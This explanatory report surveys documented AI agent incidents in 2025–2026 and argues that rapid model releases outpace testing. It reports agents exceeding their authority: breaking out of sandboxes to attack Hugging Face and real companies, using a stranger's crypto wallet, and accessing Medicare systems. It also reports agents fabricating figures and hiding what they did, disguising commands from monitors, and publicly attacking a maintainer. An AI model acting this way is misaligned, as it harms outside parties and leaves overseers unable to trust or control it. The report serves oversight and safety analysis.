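One of the first complaints about Operator came from Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at The Washington Post. In February 2025 he asked it to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for $31.43, including delivery and fees. According to the AI Incident Database, Operator skipped the confirmation it was supposed to request before buying anything.

In February 2026, an agent running on OpenClaw, the open-source assistant, submitted a change to speed up some of the code in Matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, rejected the change because the project requires a person to take responsibility for each contribution. The agent then researched him and published a blog post attacking him by name and blaming his decision on prejudice and insecurity. He learned of the post because the agent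 linked to it in the discussion of the rejected change.

The agent's owner later came forward anonymously and denied telling it to write the post. However, the file that set out the agent's personality encouraged it to hold strong opinions and not to back down. If the owner's account is accurate, which is hard to check, nobody asked for the attack, but the personality someone had specified for the agent made it more likely.

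Developers' own staff have had similar trouble. Playtech.ro's *OpenAI publică noi incidente cu AI care a încercat să ocolească regulile* describes an incident at OpenAI on 27 May 2026, when a researcher wanted an internal model to construct a mathematical proof on the local machine. The model got stuck and proposed looking at another team's work. It agreed to drop the idea when the researcher told it to, but later returned to it and, in the process, published a secret access key in a public repository. The researcher noticed before the monitoring system's alert arrived, and OpenAI disabled the keys.

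Some overreach does little harm but makes an agent's answers less trustworthy. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* describes an unreleased OpenAI model that was asked for a list of large lakes. The model found the right answer with a short program, but it also had to cite a source, so it uploaded its own file to the internet and cited that without telling the user. In another case from the same set, a model looking for a Californian county's earnings figures used someone's exposed access key without authorisation. It still couldn't find the figures, so it made some up and attributed them to the source it had failed to reach.

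### Tests that reached other people's systems

Before releasing a model, developers often test how well it can hack. A common test is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which an agent must break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag. In the summer of 2026, several developers found that their agents had attacked targets outside the exercise.

The largest case involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that OpenAI was running several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, with fewer safeguards than its products have. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. There were 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some tasks were impossible because of faults that ExploitGym's makers had not noticed.

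Agents stuck on such tasks got around their isolation and started leaving messages for one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face.

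The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of one. They obtained a limited amount of private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. Some also copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. Before reaching Hugging Face, one agent had taken over an application run by a customer of Modal, another cloud company. According to OpenAI, none of this affected its own customers' data.

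OpenAI describes the attack mainly as an attempt to cheat by looking up solutions, but METR thinks the agents attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags. However, they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected the scorer to reject any flag they had obtained the wrong way. OpenAI had never switched on that check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

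The records of the agents' reasoning suggest that at least some of them did not mistake Hugging Face for part of the exercise. One agent noted that the action was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on because it served the goal. Another hesitated until a different agent told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes.

METR's numbers are estimates. Its team spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, so it had AI agents do much of the reading, though it describes them as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, but METR says this left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR took no payment, but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its experiments.

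#### Anthropic's review of its own tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which an agent could have reached the internet. In six, an agent broke into a real organisation's systems. The agents had been told in their prompt that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment.

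In four of the six runs, all with Claude Opus 4.7, the agents attacked the same real company, which happened to share its name with the fictional target. They obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four, the agent eventually recognised in its reasoning that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In two, it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise.

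In the fifth run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, after much effort to open the account it needed. Fifteen real systems installed the package in the hour or so it was available. One belonged to a security company that installs new packages to check them for malware, and the agent used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. Early on, the model had written in its reasoning that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet was real. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computer's clock showed 2026.

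In the sixth run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it found evidence that the company was real.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to a failure of the harness and its operation than to a failure of the models' alignment. This seems fair for the early part of each run, when the agents had false information about where they were. It fits the Opus 4.7 runs less well, because they continued after the model had worked out the truth. Anthropic also notes that only its newest model stopped, but warns against reading much into three incidents that were not designed as a comparison. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a later search found a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accessed outside systems in January.

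#### Tests that had nothing to do with hacking

On 18 July 2026 the Philadelphia police received a false tip about an unsolved murder from Claude Haiku 4.5, which claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description near the street in question and offered to help. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which was the police department's page for unsolved murders. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the model's instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms.

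The department's system marked the tip as spam, so no investigator saw it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* adds that the police found no sign of access to their systems. The harm was slight, but the case shows how hard it is to define acceptable behaviour with a list of prohibitions. Filling in a stranger's enquiry form is usually harmless, and whoever wrote the list probably wasn't thinking of murder cases. The agent arguably complied with the list, though a false witness statement could count as destructive.

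In June, an internal OpenAI model researching public statistics got into non-public parts of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It had been looking for figures on medicine spending, according to the Romanian news site Financiarul. OpenAI said publicly in September that the model had struggled to find the information and then taken actions it had no permission to take. The company found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records, and a British minister said the Australian government knew of none either.

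In October, OpenAI published four more cases from June, two of which it classed as critical. In one of those, an agent that was asked for public information altered an organisation's internal system and downloaded 147,451 rows of non-public data, which it did not mention to its evaluators. In a less severe case, an agent found a cryptocurrency wallet and used it to buy something it needed for its task. The agent had considered in its reasoning whether this was allowed, and justified it on the grounds that the money was probably abandoned or that someone else would steal it anyway.

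#### The UK institute's 122 runs

Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes a similar case from July at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real projects or people. One agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no resulting harm.

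Unlike Anthropic, the institute knew its agents were online. It had deliberately given them internet access and left some of the developers' safeguards off to see the most the models could do. But it hadn't intended for the agents to involve people outside the test.

### Attacks that people directed

Other agents have done serious harm because somebody told them to. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code to try to spy on about thirty organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. The agent did most of the work, but people chose the targets and approved the important steps. The technology publication ITWeb reports that Anthropic has more recently described a Russian espionage operation in which agents automatically rebuilt malware each time security software detected it.

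These agents caused harm by doing what their operators wanted, so more obedient agents would have been no safer. The people at Hugging Face, however, would have benefited from a more obedient agent. Victims can find it hard to tell the two kinds of case apart, because an intrusion may look the same in the logs whether or not a person ordered it.

### How long it took to find out

In the cases where an agent deleted data or bought eggs, the user noticed at once. Developers often took months to notice what their own agents had done in training and testing. Each delay in the table is measured from the event, or from the earliest event if there was more than one. Several dates come from TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at the security company Mitiga.

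| Case | When it happened | Time until the developer found it | Time until the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent in training contacts an outside chatbot (OpenAI) | 20 September 2026 | About 15 minutes | About 5 days |
| Attack on Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July 2026 | 9 days | 5 days from Hugging Face, 10 from OpenAI |
| False tip to Philadelphia police (Anthropic) | 18 July 2026 | 72 days | About 12 weeks |
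| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | June 2026 | Within 84 days | About 3 months |
| Purchase from a stranger's crypto wallet (OpenAI) | 26 June 2026 | Over 2 months | Over 3 months |
| Three incidents in hacking tests (Anthropic) | From April 2026 | About 3 months | Over 3 months |
| Posts on a German wiki (OpenAI) | From mid-May 2026 | Some weeks before September | Almost 4 months |
| Break-in at three companies (Google) | May 2026 | Within 4 months | About 4 months |
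| Fourth incident in hacking tests (Anthropic) | January 2026 | About 7 months | About 8 months |

There were warning signs weeks before OpenAI noticed the Hugging Face activity. An agent left its first message for others on 12 May, during a training run, and an OpenAI team noticed both the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. In early July the agents overloaded an internal system and caused an outage. The people who responded to it did not know about the messages or see why they mattered. They repaired the system, which happened to erase the message board, and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had a new board. OpenAI noticed the activity on 19 July because of an alert about its own network, and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

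Anthropic began looking for such incidents on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and would presumably have started later without it. Anthropic acknowledges that it could have found the problem earlier by watching the logs in real time or reading the transcripts more thoroughly. The two affected organisations it could reach at first had noticed nothing. Members of Congress complained about the three-month gap in a letter published by the Office of Representative Casar.

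Even a deliberate search for misconduct can miss cases. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that Anthropic's first review overlooked a batch of transcripts, which made its July count too low. Automated checks can also miss misconduct. In one of the June cases that OpenAI published in October, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website without authorisation. The AI model that graded its work marked some answers right and others wrong, but didn't consistently flag how the agent had obtained them.

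The September case suggests that better monitoring can greatly shorten the delay. A monitor flagged the agent within about 15 minutes, and a researcher started checking three minutes later. It still took about two and a half hours to stop the run, and an agent can do a lot in that time (the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds). Such monitoring often depends on reading a model's written reasoning. Fortune (2026) reports that, in OpenAI's tests of its new model, Astra, this reasoning had come to reveal substantially less about possible misbehaviour.

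Disclosure has also been a problem. In the wiki case, outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German site for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) says the company, which had known about the episode for weeks, then admitted that it had not made it public. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said this was because the episode resembled ones it had already shared.

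That may be true, but it leaves the developer to decide whether a case is similar enough to another to keep quiet about it. The wiki's owners might also have wanted to know, even if the behaviour was familiar to OpenAI. OpenAI has since adopted a framework that lets any employee propose a case for publication, even before the company has fixed the behaviour. It published the first six cases under the framework between five weeks and almost four months after discovering them.

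Delays in disclosure matter because victims may no longer have the logs they need to check the developer's account. According to TechRadar, many organisations keep their logs for 90 days. OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare access after 84 days. If it had waited another week, an organisation with a 90-day limit could have already deleted the relevant logs.

### Why the incident counts differ

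Counts of incidents vary widely. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* listed 44 by May 2026. The Vienna Agentic Incidents Database has recorded 30 since 2022, according to ITWeb. OpenAI's page listed nine in September and 19 by mid-October. A TechRadar writer counts roughly 30 cases that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, but puts the true number at over 80 by his own tally. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Systems Show Rising Tendency to Ignore Instructions, Study Finds* reports nearly 700, from a study of more than 18,000 user interactions.

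Much of the difference comes from each list's criteria for inclusion. METR includes a case only if the agent clearly acted against the user's intention, and it scores how knowingly the agent overstepped and how much it concealed. The loss of Lemos's database would probably not qualify, because the agent seems to have mistaken the database for a test one. The Vienna list includes deletions of files and databases, intrusions, financial transactions and interference with shutdown controls. OpenAI's list covers only its own models, and the company says the list doesn't include every case it has investigated.

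The lists also depend on who publishes. Of METR's 44 cases, 21 come from system cards, the reports that Anthropic issues with its models. That large share probably reflects Anthropic's habit of publishing such details more than any difference in how its models behave. Another three cases come from OpenAI, and companies shared two anonymously. The other 18 come from METR's own evaluations, where it found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating and kept those that seemed most interesting after a quick review. METR's list excludes tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

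None of the 44 agents on METR's list had effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs. METR found this somewhat reassuring, since routine monitoring could have caught them all. But before the summer ended, METR found in the Hugging Face investigation that agents had disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though always on a small scale.

It isn't clear what counts as one incident. The attack on Hugging Face could count once, or 700 times if each agent counts separately, though the agents were hardly independent, because many joined after reading what others had written. Anthropic's three incidents involved six runs. One entry on OpenAI's page covers 27 occasions on which a model inserted unrelated instructions into its own summaries.

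The number of reported incidents can rise without agents behaving worse, because a company will find more of them when it starts searching its old records or gives its staff a way to report them. OpenAI's page doubled in length within weeks, but most of the cases on it date from May or June.

These totals can't be converted into rates because nobody knows how many runs the agents in general use have made. METR's 44 cases could represent one run in a thousand or one in a billion. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes OpenAI's warning that its own reports "shouldn't be considered reflective of how often misalignment occurs".

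Incident rates are hard to compare even when the total number of runs is known. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 are about one in 23,500, whereas the UK institute's ten out of 122 are about one in twelve. The institute had left its agents online with a hard challenge and fewer safeguards, so the difference is weak evidence about whose agents are safer. Anthropic's later search found four incidents in all across roughly 481 million transcripts, but most of those transcripts may never have given an agent the opportunity to attack anyone.

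The records also contain little information about causes. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, argue that existing reporting relies mostly on public data, which leaves out the agent's reasoning, its browsing history and other sensitive details that investigators need. Most of what is known about the Replit and PocketOS deletions comes from the people affected. The Hugging Face attack is far better understood because OpenAI gave outsiders more than a thousand transcripts.

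### How far the tests apply to products

The most serious break-ins happened in tests, usually with safeguards reduced and often on tasks that told the agent to hack something. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what its agents did. These are good reasons not to treat one in twelve as the chance that an office assistant asked to help with a sales proposal will attack a stranger.

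The reply has limits, though, because the models still had their safety training even though Anthropic had removed the classifiers and monitoring that it puts around its products. Opus 4.7 carried on attacking a company that it had identified as real in its reasoning. If a product based on the same model wouldn't do this, that may be largely because of the software around it, in which case safety depends on that software covering every case. Classifiers that look for hacking might not stop an agent from emptying a table of users during a routine clean-up.

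Agents also meet impossible tasks outside benchmarks, since ordinary use involves bugs they can't fix and figures nobody has published. In two tasks that weren't hacking exercises, OpenAI's models went wrong over such figures while looking for medicine spending in Australia and earnings in California.

The tests also harmed people who weren't taking part. A TechRadar article estimates that about half of the incidents disclosed between July and October reached an outside party. The agents that harmed Hugging Face had not been released.

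It's also easier to find incidents in tests than in ordinary use. A developer can search millions of its own test transcripts, but privacy rules limit how far it can look into customers' sessions, and a business that loses data to its own agent may prefer not to disclose it. So the severe cases on record would tend to come from tests even if ordinary use produced just as many. Ordinary use does produce some. METR believes most of the 24 cases it took from public documents happened while people were using the agents for real work.

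## Why the speed of release weakened assurance

Anthropic had already released newer models when it discovered in July 2026 that Claude Opus 4.7 had broken into a real company's systems during tests. Its findings about Opus 4.7 might not apply to those newer models. Companies that use agents have the same problem with their own tests, because an agent often changes before they finish testing it.

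### What a test result applies to

A test of an agent covers one combination of model, harness, tools and permissions. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 commercial agents, warns that documents describing only the model may give buyers and regulators false assurance. An agent's safety also depends on its planning, memory, tools and degree of autonomy.

Google DeepMind's security team ranks models by how well they resist attacks such as prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent will read. According to ITPro's *There needs to be an order of magnitude more effort*, John Flynn, who leads the team, told the RSAC security conference in 2025 that the ranking was a good starting point, but that once a model was inside an application and could call functions, its behaviour didn't always match the test results.

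Different changes put different results in doubt:

| What changes | Results that may no longer hold | Results that mostly still hold |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Which steps the agent chooses, when it asks for help, how accurately it reports | Whether the harness blocks a forbidden action |
| Harness | What the agent remembers, when it stops for approval | How the model answers a direct question |
| Tools | What the agent can affect, and what outside text reaches it | How it handles tasks that need only the old tools |
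| Permissions | How much damage a mistake can do | How often the agent attempts something it shouldn't |

The right-hand column is only a rough guide. The prompt describes every available tool, so adding a tool can change the model's behaviour even on tasks that don't need it. A block in the harness may also have looked reliable only because the old model never made a serious attempt to get around it.

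Suppose a firm wants an agent to handle refunds. It writes 80 scenarios, such as a customer who returns half an order, and runs each one ten times. Testing ten scenarios a week takes eight weeks, but the supplier replaces the model at the start of week seven. The firm finishes on schedule with 780 acceptable results out of 800, or 97.5%.

That figure doesn't describe any agent the firm could deploy. The old model got 588 of its 600 runs right (98%) and the new one got 192 of 200 (96%), but they faced different scenarios, so the new model may be slightly worse or the last twenty scenarios may be harder. If the half-returned order came up in week two, nobody knows how the new model handles it.

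Some of the work from the first six weeks is still useful. The firm can reuse its scenarios, and if the harness blocks any refund above £100, it should also block those requested by the new model. Running the 60 missing scenarios on the new model would take another six weeks at the same pace. A firm that can run and judge all its tests automatically overnight has a much smaller problem. The slow parts are probably those that need people, such as a trial with real customers or a specialist's review of doubtful answers.

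If a full test takes T weeks, the model changes every R weeks, and the firm adopts each new model at once, it has a fully tested agent for this share of the time:

max(0, 1 − T/R)

If a firm adopts a new model every seven weeks and each test takes two weeks, it runs a tested agent about 71% of the time. If each test takes eight weeks, it never runs a tested agent, because the next model arrives before the test ends. The firm could instead keep the old model until it has tested the new one, if the supplier still offers the old one. Its agent would then always be tested, but it would be at least eight weeks old, and the firm would have to wait for any safety improvements in the newer model.

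### How quickly models replaced one another

A seven-week interval is realistic for the most capable models. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into an index of capability. The leader on that index changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median time in the lead was about seven weeks.

Even firms that stayed with one supplier, as many do, faced frequent releases. Anthropic released four major models between 9 June and 22 September 2026, on average one every five weeks, although they belonged to more than one product line. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. An eight-week test that started the day GPT-6 Astra launched would have ended less than three weeks before its successor's release. OpenAI had planned to release another version in between.

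One new model can change several products at once. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced the new models for ChatGPT Work, Codex and the API together, so developers who had built their own agents on OpenAI's models could upgrade them too.

A small change in version number doesn't guarantee a small change in behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), whose main findings thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the new models performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, which is how well a model's behaviour fits what its developer intends. But the new models were more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work. They were also easier to talk into breaking their rules, and OpenAI adjusted them in response. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness, the recognition that it is probably being tested, and in some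 tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

A customer who relied on the agent's closing report to catch problems would have had good reason to test the report's reliability again, even though most of the results had barely changed.

### What developers publish about their agents

Most companies don't build the models their agents use, so they depend partly on evidence from their suppliers. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* examines how much of that evidence is public.

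The researchers started with 95 candidates, which they found with the help of language models and checked against existing lists. To qualify, an agent had to reach at least level 2 on Feng and colleagues' scale of autonomy, where the user and the agent plan and work together. It also had to make at least three tool calls on its own toward a broadly stated goal, be able to change things on a computer, and adapt to new tasks.

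The agent also needed some prominence, which it could show through at least 10,000 web searches, 20,000 GitHub stars if it was open source, a developer worth $1 billion or more, or a developer that had joined certain industry groups or safety commitments. Finally, the public had to be able to use the agent for general work without engineering skills. This ruled out tools that only write code, but Claude Code qualified because it has other uses.

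Thirty agents met the selection criteria. Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, 1,350 in all. The researchers used public information up to 31 December 2025 and did not test any of the agents themselves. To keep the standards consistent, each person covered the same categories for every agent, and at least one colleague reviewed each entry. They settled 37 disagreements by discussion. Developers had four weeks to send corrections, but the researchers received substantive comments on only four agents.

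Of the 30 agents, 24 were released or received major agentic updates in 2024–2025. The release dates, which cluster in late 2024 and 2025, are stronger evidence of acceleration than this count, because a popular software product would normally get a major update within two years anyway.

Eight of the fields for each agent concerned safety, evaluation and social impact:

| Type of agent | Number | Usual level of autonomy | Safety fields with no public information |
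|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, such as Claude Code and ChatGPT Agent | 12 | 1–3 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| Browser, such as Comet and ChatGPT Atlas | 5 | 4–5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Enterprise, such as Copilot Studio | 13 | 1–2 while a customer designs the agent, 3–5 once it is running | 69 of 104 (66%) |

Of the 240 safety fields, 135 (56%) were empty, compared with only about 8% of the other fields. Developers evidently document their agents, but say much less about safety than about features. They said least about the two types of agent that act with the least supervision.

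Perplexity's Comet gives users little chance to intervene once it has started. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of it as an agent and no outside testing, though Perplexity had published research on defending against prompt injection. By contrast, Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields.

Only four of the 30 agents had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. *The AI Agent Index*, the project's website, counts 13 agents at the highest levels of autonomy, and only four of those disclose any safety evaluation of the agent. Developers had published no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, but had reported capability test results for nine.

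An agent with an empty field in the survey may still have been tested. The company may have kept its results private or published them in a language other than English or Mandarin, the only two the survey covered. Private tests can help the developer, but customers can't check whether the developer tested the same model they will receive. The survey also predates the releases of 2026, so its percentages shouldn't be read as current.

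Enterprise products make the missing evidence harder to replace. Customers of HubSpot's Breeze make agents by filling in templates, and HubSpot can't foresee every use. The agents ask for approval by default, but customers can set them to start automatically and act without it. Only the customer can test the finished agent, though without being able to inspect the model, and a small business may not realise that testing is its responsibility.

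Nearly all 30 agents relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. The exceptions came mostly from Chinese developers, who run their own models. A flaw in one family can therefore appear in many products at once, including competitors' products. If a new version of a model is more likely to omit obstacles from its reports, every agent built on it may do the same until somebody notices.

Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that the concentration also has an advantage, because evaluators can focus on a handful of models and a fix to one of them could benefit many products. But evaluators would still have to test each product's tools and permissions. Nine of the agents also let users choose among models from different suppliers, so a customer can replace the most important part of a system after it has been tested.

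### Why developers worried, and kept releasing

Specialists who test AI systems were already saying in 2025 that they couldn't keep up. Jade Leung, chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute, told that year's RSAC conference that evaluating dangerous capabilities was very hard to do well and that people underestimated how unsettled the science still was. Only some companies had built substantial teams. She thought the work needed about ten times as much effort, ITPro reports.

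Daniel Rohrer of the chipmaker Nvidia, on the same panel, thought companies should evaluate whole systems and continue after deployment. He was less troubled by what a general model might do, because a company that needs it for one job can restrict it to that job. He would remain comfortable as long as people's ability to control AI grew along with its capabilities. That condition is reasonable, but by the summer of 2026 many people inside the leading companies doubted that they could meet it.

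In July 2026, 1,171 employees of those companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The statement warns that AI may soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow progress. The refund agent with outdated tests is a narrower case of the same concern, that systems will change faster than people can check them.

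The signatories also say their employers hadn't slowed down because each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to do so alone. A developer that waits eight weeks bears the whole cost of the delay, while any gain in public safety also benefits rivals that didn't wait. The cost is higher when customers can choose a different model from a menu.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that it would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Companies seldom have such a lead in a market that moves this fast, so the new condition would rarely require Anthropic to stop. The change is understandable, since a company that stops while others continue may lose its influence without making the world any safer.

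Competition can affect safety decisions in more established industries too. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, an article from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, cites the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. According to the article, engineers had disabled an emergency brake because they feared it would make the car look overcautious compared with competitors' vehicles.

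Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes competition can also raise standards. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. He says other companies usually took more interest in those practices after a few recruits had done so. This could work for a practice that is cheap to copy, but it seems less likely to persuade a rival to postpone a product, because the recruits gained might not make up for the customers lost.

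On 12 September, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that called for slower progress on the most advanced AI. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that within nine hours the four biggest AI developers had endorsed a slower pace. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) points out that the companies could have slowed their own work at any time. Instead, they made proposals that depended on one another and, to some extent, on government. Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to sell shares to the public, although OpenAI said it would hold off for the year while it worked on safety.

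### The pauses of 2026

Both companies did hold some work back.

| When | What the developer held back | Its stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2026 | OpenAI paused some training | The attack on Hugging Face |
| 20 September to 1 October 2026 | OpenAI paused training and internal use of its most capable models | A model in training had reached the internet |
| Late September 2026 | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | It fell short on staying within its authority and reporting its work |
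| November 2026 to at least January 2027 | Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model | To improve security and alignment |

OpenAI made its September announcement just after disclosing that agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. It expected to have to pause again as AI developed, according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026).

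During its 11-day pause in training, OpenAI set teams of agents to look for ways out of its isolated test environments, and they found previously unknown software flaws. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that some of these flaws had let agents reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened network access and improved its monitoring before it resumed training. It would presumably have found some of the flaws without pausing, but the result suggests that even a short delay can be useful if developers spend it testing.

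In October, two outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, also reported several weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its safeguards for released products. The reviewers had not checked the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so their findings applied to a system that had since changed.

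GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a developer withholding an agent because of how it behaved. OpenAI had expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. In internal tests it failed to follow instructions, went beyond its assigned tasks and tried to deceive researchers, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which draws on a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI described the problems more mildly, telling reporters that the model was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done.

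About seven weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the release came days before Anthropic's shares began trading, and that OpenAI claimed to beat Anthropic's best Fable model on a test of professional work. The new model may well be a great improvement on the shelved one, but according to the system card, it was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles it knew about. Reporting to users was one of the two things OpenAI had wanted to improve.

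Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training in which a model acquires its basic abilities, for six weeks. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, says that how safely a model behaves depends on the care its developers take. In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), he calls six weeks a very substantial delay in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He adds that no incident prompted the delay. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), smaller research projects continued, and Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Dozens of engineers had already moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and more than a hundred other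 employees were to follow.

Tech Trenches' sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can confirm when pretraining starts. The company had mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale and warned investors there that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. The writer accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But he notes that Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after the September essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

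His objection is partly unfair, because Anthropic was also withholding some newer models from general release until it had better safeguards against misuse. By his own account, it had earlier withheld Mythos from February to June. But delaying the next model's training doesn't give customers more time to test the agents they already have. OpenAI launched two other models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, around the time of its September pause. For people who rely on tests of current products, a longer interval between releases would matter more than a later start to training.

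By late November, many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly believed that their most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which reprints an Axios article, says Amodei partly confirmed this by acknowledging that Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule. He now wanted a law requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next. OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, with proof of safeguards required before each new threshold. Anthropic had meanwhile adopted its own 14-day wait, with exemptions for safety and security research. These waits apply to building new models, so they would slow releases only indirectly.

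### Arguments against slowing down

President Trump considers fears about AI overblown. In September he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because others wanted to stop its progress while it was far ahead of China. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that month that no industry-wide slowdown was necessary and, according to ETV Bharat, cited Meta's decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns. His example shows that a company can hold back a product without an agreement. But companies with more to lose by waiting may not do the same, and others may not find the problem before release.

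David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that entrench the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argued that large developers can absorb the fixed costs of audits and assessments, but businesses that make many small custom models cannot. The objection has some force because an eight-week test costs roughly the same whether an agent has a hundred users or a million. It would be weaker against rules that applied only to the largest models. Safety advocates also reply that small models can be dangerous, especially when anyone can download them and remove their safeguards.

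Even Amodei opposes a full pause. He considers it infeasible, and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the technology has great benefits. Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, disagrees in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the US lead over China, so he wants an early pause and a serious attempt at an international agreement. If that attempt failed, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China. Much of their disagreement is about how long it would take to learn to make very advanced AI safe, which the record of today's agents can't settle.

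Another practical argument for early release is that people discover things in use that no test would have revealed. Anthropic released computer use early partly for this reason. CFG wants stricter control before development, yet some of its evidence supports this argument. Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users only after its release, and people got round ChatGPT's safety measures within a day of its launch despite extensive testing. Another two months of testing might not have revealed either problem.

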